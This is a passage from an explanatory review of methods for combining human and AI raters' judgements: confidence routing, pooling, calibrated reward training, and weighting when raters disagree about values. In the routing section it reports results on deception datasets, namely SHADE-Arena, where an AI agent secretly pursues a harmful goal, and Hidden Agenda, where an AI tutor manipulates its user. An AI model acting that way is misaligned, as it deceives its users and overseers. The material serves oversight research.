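Xu and colleagues compared several routing rules on the full test set. The simplest sent an item to humans when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. A second rule also required the humans' confidence to be above a separate threshold, and a third required it to be at least as high as the AI's.

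| Method | Correct answers on 952 items |
|---|---|
| Human majority | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 68.9% |
| Routing by the AI's confidence | 69.2% |
| Routing by both confidences (either rule) | 69.3% |

The best rules gained 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four items. Three of the four were factual questions from a dataset called FACTS Search, where accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%. That matches the 1.6-point gain in the fact-checking experiment, though three items are far too few to confirm that gain. Using people's stated confidence as well as the AI's added only one correct answer.

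The study was too small to tell whether the overall gain was real. The researchers estimated that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of this size, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive at the usual significance level. They had calculated that they needed about 1,500 items to detect an effect as large as the one Jain and colleagues found, but they had fewer than that left for the test after setting aside 40% of the items. The result shows only that any benefit on this mixture of tasks was probably small, not that routing fails.

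The gain was limited partly because the AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%. By the same figures, the AI was right and the majority wrong on about 28% of items. When only one of them was right, it was the AI about three times out of four, so a routing rule also had to be very selective to help.

The AI's confidence was also a weak guide to the items on which humans could help. Many of the questions that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. On the 122 test items where it was least confident for each dataset, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority 35.2%, so sending all of them to humans would have lowered accuracy. If it were possible to choose the better answer each time, accuracy on these items would have been 53.3%.

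On the deception datasets, the AI rater's confidence did not predict whether it was right. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence only about half the time, as it would by chance. As with human raters, recalibration can't fix this. The worst case was SHADE-Arena, where the task is to spot an AI agent secretly pursuing a harmful goal. The AI rater was right on only 59.4% of these items but remained highly confident.

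People also had something to add on deception. On Hidden Agenda, a dataset in which an AI tutor tries to manipulate its user, people were right 83.3% of the time and the AI 81.7%. People tended to notice social manipulation, while the AI noticed technical threats, so a developer could assign items to people or the AI by type of threat instead of by confidence. Factual questions may similarly be assigned by type, because all 12 that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one simple search.

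Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised individual accuracy on the least-confident items from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the fact-checking experiment, where seeing a wrong verdict made people less accurate than they had been without help.

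The study's design may have understated what people can contribute. The participants were not experts, although some questions needed advanced scientific knowledge. The instructions also let them consult AI tools, but not rely on them exclusively. Participants who used these tools may have repeated the AI rater's mistakes, leaving fewer items on which a human could correct it.

### Pooling the two judgements

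Routing gives the whole decision to one side, even when the other has useful information. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, pool both judgements with logistic regression. For a choice between two options, the formula is

P(first option is correct) = sigmoid(β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M)

The size of x_H is the human's stated confidence, and its sign is positive if she chose the first option and negative if she chose the second. The machine's x_M works the same way. The regression fits the weights β on questions with known answers, so a member whose confidence better predicts the correct answer gets a larger weight. The regression can be extended to more members by adding terms.

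In a hypothetical example, the human's weight is 2, the machine's is 3 and β₀ is zero. The machine chooses the second option with a confidence of 0.4, which contributes −1.2. If the human chooses the first option with a confidence of 0.9, she contributes 1.8, and the combined probability of her option is 65%. If her confidence is 0.3, she contributes 0.6, and the probability falls to 35%. The machine's larger weight usually gives it more influence, but the human can overrule it when her confidence is high and its confidence is low.

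This is close to the log-odds rule. If each x were a calibrated log-odds weight and the members' errors were independent, β_H and β_M would both ideally be 1. The fitted values can be smaller when members are overconfident or tend to make correlated errors. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2022) introduced an earlier method that explicitly estimates the correlation between human and machine confidence. Yáñez and colleagues found that their simpler regression was more accurate and much faster.

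Their main test was BrainBench, in which people and language models read two versions of a neuroscience abstract and pick the one with the real results. GPT-4 wrote the altered versions of 100 abstracts. The researchers used 503 judgements from 171 neuroscience experts, who marked their confidence on a slider. The AI raters were Llama 2 models of three sizes. Each model's choice was the version whose text it predicted better, and its confidence was the difference in how well it predicted the two versions.

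The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding a human improved every combination of models. Pairing a model with a human also worked better than pairing it with another model. Abstracts that were difficult for one model tended to be difficult for the others, while the experts had trouble with different ones, so a human was more likely than another model to correct a model's mistake.

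To test the role of confidence, the researchers gave every judgement a confidence of 1 and fitted the weights again. Accuracy fell, and teams with a human no longer did reliably better than teams of models alone. The formula predicts this for a pair, because when confidence doesn't vary, the member with the larger weight decides every disagreement. The pair then copies that member unless β₀ strongly favours one option. But the test removed the humans' and the models' confidence together, so it doesn't show how much the experts' own reports contributed.

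Confidence made no such difference in a second task, in which 145 people and five image classifiers identified objects in distorted pictures. Adding a human still improved the machine teams. But human-machine teams did equally well with and without confidence, and machine-only teams did better without it. The classifiers reported high confidence nearly all the time, so their confidence was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

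Pooling had a good chance of succeeding on BrainBench. The human members were experts, and Yáñez and colleagues chose weaker models and the set of abstracts on which humans came closest to the models' performance, because they expected a human to add little to a far better model. Pooling also needs a human judgement on every item, whereas the fact-checking experiment could have used human judgements on only 15% of its sentences.

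### Training AI raters to report better confidence

Both designs depend on the AI's confidence, which developers can try to improve through training. *Judging with Confidence* trains AI raters to predict what share of people would prefer each of two responses. One version learns from 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each, and the other from 50,000 comparisons with one vote each. In the second version, the model outputs a probability and receives a reward based on the Brier score. A single vote is weak evidence of how divided people are, but over many similar comparisons the model gets the most reward by predicting the true share.

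With the same total number of votes, the version with one vote per comparison did better, probably because it covered ten times as many comparisons. For a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, agreement with the majority rose to 87%, compared with 81% for the best method that didn't retrain the model. The trained model was also less sensitive to the order of the two responses, giving the same verdict 89% of the time when they were swapped, up from 73% for the untrained model when it stated a probability.

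The predicted shares were still rough. For the Gemma model, the mean squared error was 0.076, so a prediction typically missed the measured share by about 28 percentage points. Rescaling the untrained model's probabilities gave a typical error of 29 points and slightly better calibration than training did on one standard measure. Training helped the other model tested, Qwen, more, with a typical error of 30 points compared with 34 for rescaling.

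The "people" in this experiment were also simulated, with Gemini 2.5 Flash producing all the votes while playing randomly chosen characters. The researchers compared their models with human judgements on another dataset, where the Gemma model agreed with the majority of three experts 73% of the time. That comparison tested whether the model could predict which response the majority preferred, but not whether it could predict how divided people were.

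The difference between a predicted share and confidence also matters for routing. If an AI rater gives 50% because people are evenly split, asking more people will only confirm the split. If it gives 50% because it can't tell whether a program works, a human can run the program and find out.

### When a combination beats its better member

Routing can beat both the humans and the AI only if each is better than the other on the items it decides. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI led by 10 points on the sentences it kept, and the humans led by 11 on those they received. On the varied tasks, the humans were slightly behind even where the AI was least sure. A developer can check whether this condition holds by comparing human and AI accuracy at each level of AI confidence on a few hundred gold questions.

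Discrimination, meaning how well an AI rater's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, matters more for routing than calibration does, though Jain and colleagues write that routing needs a well-calibrated rater. Suppose an AI reports 90% confidence on items it gets right 60% of the time, and 99% on items it gets right 95% of the time. It is badly overconfident, but sending humans every item below 95% confidence would still send them the right ones. An AI that always reported 88% and was right 88% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because its confidence would be the same for every item.

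Similarly, in a two-way choice, pooling improves on the AI alone only if it overturns some of the AI's verdicts and more than half of those were wrong. If the human's and the AI's errors are independent, the human should overturn the AI only when her judgement is more reliable than the AI's on that item. Suppose the AI is right at least 80% of the time even when it is least sure, and a rater is right 75% of the time when she is most sure. Under a correct weighting, she would never change the verdict, however well calibrated she was.

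Several such raters could still overturn the AI's verdict together. If three of them independently disagree with an AI that is 95% reliable on the item, their combined odds are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, against 19 to 1 for the AI. But if the raters' errors correlate at 0.3, the earlier correction for shared mistakes reduces their odds to about 8 to 1, and the AI's verdict should stand. As AI raters improve, human raters will therefore need better evidence, such as test results or expert knowledge, more than better weights.

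These calculations use the AI's true reliability, but its stated confidence can be much higher, as on SHADE-Arena. When the AI is confident but wrong, routing would never send the case to a human, and pooling would give the AI's verdict a large weight. To find such mistakes, a developer should also send humans a random sample of the AI's most confident verdicts, without showing them what the AI decided.

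## When raters disagree about values and not facts

The formulas for combining raters' votes assume that when two raters disagree, at least one is wrong. But if one rater wants a chatbot to joke about religion and another does not, both may be reporting their own views accurately. Training still has to turn their votes into labels or rewards, but a confidence weight no longer measures how strongly a vote is evidence for a correct answer.

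### Evidence and voting power

Under the log-odds rule, a vote from a rater who is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 19. If neither answer is correct, there are no such odds, and her weight only gives her more votes.

Suppose ten raters compare a gentle reply with a blunt one. Seven prefer the gentle reply and are each 65% sure, while three prefer the blunt reply and are each 95% sure. A plain vote favours the gentle reply by 7 to 3. Weighting each vote by its log-odds gives the gentle reply 4.33 and the blunt reply 8.83, so the blunt reply wins, with a calculated 99% probability of being "correct".

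If the raters were judging whether a program works, and their confidence was calibrated and their evidence separate, the developer should accept the 99% figure. On a question of tone, the figure is not a probability. It results from giving each of the three raters almost five times as many votes as each of the seven. The three would have overruled the others at any confidence above 81%.

### Whether strength of feeling should count

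There is a case for siding with the three raters. The seven may hardly notice the difference between the replies, while the three may find the gentle one too evasive to use. If the aim is to maximize overall satisfaction, stronger preferences should count for more.

Plain comparisons don't record how strongly raters hold their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that one comparison per rater can't distinguish people who are all indifferent from people who are evenly split between strong opposing views. If 45% of people prefer A by a reward gap of 10 and 55% prefer B by a gap of 2.3, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that A wins half of all comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent, even though A's average reward is 3.2 higher than B's.

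When raters disagree about values, a developer may end up with a response that satisfies them less on average than the best one would. This loss can be measured by dividing the best response's average reward by the chosen response's, and taking the largest ratio consistent with the votes. This worst-case ratio depends on η, which measures how sharply raters' choices follow their rewards. When η is large, the worst-case ratio for ordinary Bradley-Terry training is at least about η, and no method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a ratio below about half of η. Under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover how strongly different kinds of people feel.

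Hesitant raters may also have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The researchers also looked at 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave very different scores to identical responses, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference. Giving such answers less weight reduces noise without discounting anyone's view.

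These arguments support measuring preference strength, not confidence. A rater who cares deeply about a moral dilemma but sees merit on both sides might report 55% confidence. Log-odds weighting would give her about a fifteenth of the weight of a rater who is 95% sure of a slight preference.

Asking about preference strength would be more relevant, but one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and no gold question can put their answers on a common scale. There is also a democratic objection to weighting raters by their record. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) discuss anonymity, the requirement that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Anonymity rules out such weights. They suggest that developers might still want to give more experienced raters more weight, for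 example, and leave open whether democratic norms should apply to AI training.

Weighting raters by the confidence they write on their ballots passes this test, because anyone could have written the same number. But in practice, some people are much more willing to write high numbers than others.

### Who gains influence

In the Russian general-knowledge study, men reported more confidence than women on history questions but were no more accurate. If people reported confidence the same way on a question of values, and a panel with equal numbers of men and women split by gender, log-odds weights would give the men 63% of the voting power. Women would have to make up 63% of the panel to have equal voting power. The study tested factual knowledge in one country, so the difference may not be the same size in chatbot ratings.

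Cultural habits in reporting confidence could have a larger effect. If raters in one country rarely go above 80% while equally sure raters elsewhere report 95%, the second group would get more than twice the weight. Recalibration could correct this on factual questions, but questions of taste have no right answers to calibrate against. Ghafouri and colleagues add that survey questions often work differently across cultural groups. Raters may also read "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or practical, and be equally sure of their answers.

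Confidence weighting favoured the minority in the example, but it can also favour the majority. Koriat found that people who chose the more common answer tended to be surer of it, even when it was wrong. If the same is true of tastes, weighting would usually enlarge the majority's lead. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority voting, which weights raters equally, can also under-represent some demographic groups. A developer who adds confidence weights should therefore compare each group's share of the total weight with its share of the raters.

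### The incentive to exaggerate

Once raters know that confidence increases their influence, they have a reason to overstate it. A rater who is 65% sure but reports 95% gets 4.8 times the weight she would get by reporting honestly. On a factual question, gold answers could reveal the overstatement and the Brier score would penalise it, but a question of taste has no outcome to score. If the seven hesitant raters also reported 95%, the vote would return to 7 to 3. The weights become useless if everyone exaggerates, and honest raters lose influence if only some do.

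Raters can gain by lying even on ordinary rating scales. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a rater who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, she lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the score she wants. The median is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0, so using the median removes her reason to lie. But they note that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonest votes.

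*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that raters may misreport their preferences to change how the finished system behaves, although most training methods assume honesty. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) adds that raters who give feedback repeatedly have more opportunity to do this, and that it is hard to detect because their preferences are hidden and change over time. Many hired raters probably don't care enough about the finished system to try. The risk is greater when a developer invites the public or campaign groups to help decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion or immigration.

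One protection is to give every rater the same total weight to divide among her judgements. A rater who claimed certainty every time would then weight all her judgements equally. Differences in average confidence between men and women, or between countries, would also no longer affect how much total weight each rater gets. A rater could still save her weight for the pairs she most wants to influence, but the developer would at least see which ones matter to her.

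### What raters disagree about

How often this problem arises depends on why raters disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes into ten categories, using contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
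| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the system is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Errors played a part in at most a quarter of the contested pairs, and they are the category where confidence could most clearly serve as evidence. The other categories are mostly about style, refusals and unclear requests. The percentages are approximate, because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs. Disagreements in the other categories can also be partly factual. For example, raters who disagree about safety may differ on how likely a response is to cause harm.

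Standard reward models treated many of these contested pairs as if raters agreed. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on raters' combined scores to predict each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. When raters agreed on the better response, the model scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average. The gap was 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie.

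AI judges made the same mistake. On MultiPref, one picked a winner in 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed and in 76% of the most divisive ones. In WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, 21 of the 50 requests that the researchers' model ranked as most divisive involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse. In all 21, the judge preferred the response that complied. A developer whose chatbot refused whenever some people objected would lose points for that policy.

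*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that training on majority labels made a classifier overconfident about posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. The study covers one dataset, and its claim that the same applies to RLHF is a hypothesis. It also warns that a 2-to-1 split may mean only that one rater misread the post.

Other researchers have worked on reward models that predict a range of rewards, as Zhang and colleagues' best models did. A common version gives each response a mean reward μ and a spread σ, and predicts choices from

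(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

Doubling every mean and every spread leaves this ratio unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show how large the spreads are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by adding rough quality labels, such as good, normal and bad.

A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't represent the ratings of a response that half of raters love and half hate. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use a model that starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a reward. Repeating this many times produces a set of possible rewards, which can form several clusters. They report that the clusters become more distinct as human disagreement grows, and that using the model for RLHF improved the trained chatbot. But for ordinary scoring they average the rewards, which merges the opposing views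 again. A developer who wants to preserve the disagreement has to decide how the system should use it.

### Predicting the whole spread of opinion

One option is to estimate how opinions are distributed in the wider population before choosing a response. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an abortion policy and a traffic policy that each have 60% approval. A finer rating scale may show that opinions on abortion cluster at the extremes, while opinions on traffic stay near the middle.

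Researchers asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with older or younger relatives. People answered on an 11-point scale. The researchers used answers from up to 20 people to predict the other 19 people's answers. They compared a simple average of the observed distribution, adjusted towards a prior expectation, with a model that had learned from other questions how people's answers relate.

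The learned model barely helped with yes-or-no answers, but it needed 44% fewer people to match the average with five-point answers and 54% fewer with 11-point answers. It needed fewer because averaging discards information. To estimate how many people would answer 4 or more, averaging counts only those who did, so it treats a 3 the same as a −5. The learned model can treat a 3 as a sign that others are probably close to 4.

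A developer with only five raters per response could use this method to estimate public opinion more accurately, without deciding that some raters deserve more say. But the questions were about personal attitudes, so the savings could differ for ratings of chatbot responses.

### Training several reward models

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues train a small set of reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people. If 70% of raters prefer the gentle reply, models with 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. They call this pairwise calibration, and measure the error as the squared difference between the share of raters and the share of model weight, averaged over pairs of replies.

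The method adds one model at a time. Each new model learns from the difference between the raters' vote shares and the shares the existing models produce, and the method then adjusts all the models' weights. It doesn't require the raters' identities. On four datasets, combinations of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks one side could. For a 70-to-30 split, such a model's squared error can't be lower than 0.3² = 0.09.

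That comparison is easy to win because an ordinary reward model trained on soft labels can also predict 70%. Having several models helps later, when reinforcement learning trains a chatbot to maximise reward. Training on a single reward model can turn a 70% preference for gentle replies into a chatbot that is nearly always gentle. A developer with several reward models can instead train a separate chatbot on each, then show users a range of answers, let them choose, or pick a chatbot at random in proportion to the weights.

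Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many different mixtures of opinion produce the same vote shares, so the models don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. They also say that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on highly sensitive issues. Random selection would be a poor choice for factual questions because if 30% of raters believed a false claim, the system would endorse it 30% of the time.

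### Choosing a voting rule

A developer who needs a single ranking can choose a voting rule for its properties. Standard training already uses one implicitly. Halpern and colleagues explain in their social-choice survey that, with unlimited data and a reward model free to score each response separately, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Training produces this ranking because, at the lowest loss, each response's predicted average win rate equals its real one, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate. Training on majority labels instead follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head votes each response wins.

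Conitzer and colleagues show how much the rule can matter with 23 voters and three options.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. In head-to-head votes, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The ranked-pairs method drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, so B wins. A reward model trained on the three majority labels would score all three options equally.

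Another rule, the maximal lottery, chooses at random with probabilities that no alternative can beat on average. Here it picks B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a chatbot towards probabilities of this kind by making it compete with versions of itself. According to the survey, this method's worst case is about half of η when η is large, which is the best possible.

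The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. This may suit a general-purpose chatbot, but it can also reward blandness. A more serious weakness is that near-duplicates, which chatbots produce all the time, can change the winner. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B. If the developer adds a paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B, A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind. The survey describes a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates and, unlike confidence weighting, does not change any rater's voting power.

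### Separating the factual part from the evaluative part

Many ratings mix facts and values, so a developer needs to know where weighting by confidence can help. A practical test is whether evidence would settle the disagreement. The question is factual if running a program, checking a source or waiting for an outcome would lead the raters to agree, and probably about values if they would still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

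To help separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts, a developer can have raters judge a sample of contested pairs independently, then show them the relevant evidence and ask again. Asking some of them again a few weeks later would help identify raters with no stable opinion. The developer can then split the rating form into questions of fact and questions of value. For example, one MultiPref request is for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Whether a method is likely to injure the animal is a factual question, so calibrated confidence can help the developer combine the answers. The developer can count every rater's answer equally on whether a chatbot should give such advice at all, since that is a question of values.

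Splitting the form leaves open how to combine the two parts. One response may contain a small error but have a much better tone than another, and raters can reasonably disagree about whether the error or the tone matters more. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a design in which raters judge responses against several stated principles, and the system learns separately how to rate responses on each principle and how to combine the ratings. This design makes the trade-off visible, but someone still has to choose it.

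The test can also make confusion look like a difference in values. Raters who need clearer instructions may keep disagreeing after they see the evidence because they interpret "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that repeating questions won't reveal the confusion, because each rater applies her own interpretation consistently. Agreement can also be misleading if raters give way to social pressure or a persuasive but false explanation.

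The test is weakest when nobody can produce the evidence that would settle a disagreement, as in AISI's case of a model that knows more than its raters. Suppose experts disagree about whether a complex program has a security flaw, and no available test can settle the question. Their disagreement will persist as a difference in taste would, even though one side is wrong. If a developer treated it as a disagreement about values and preserved both views, some of the resulting reward models would favour the program even if it was unsafe.
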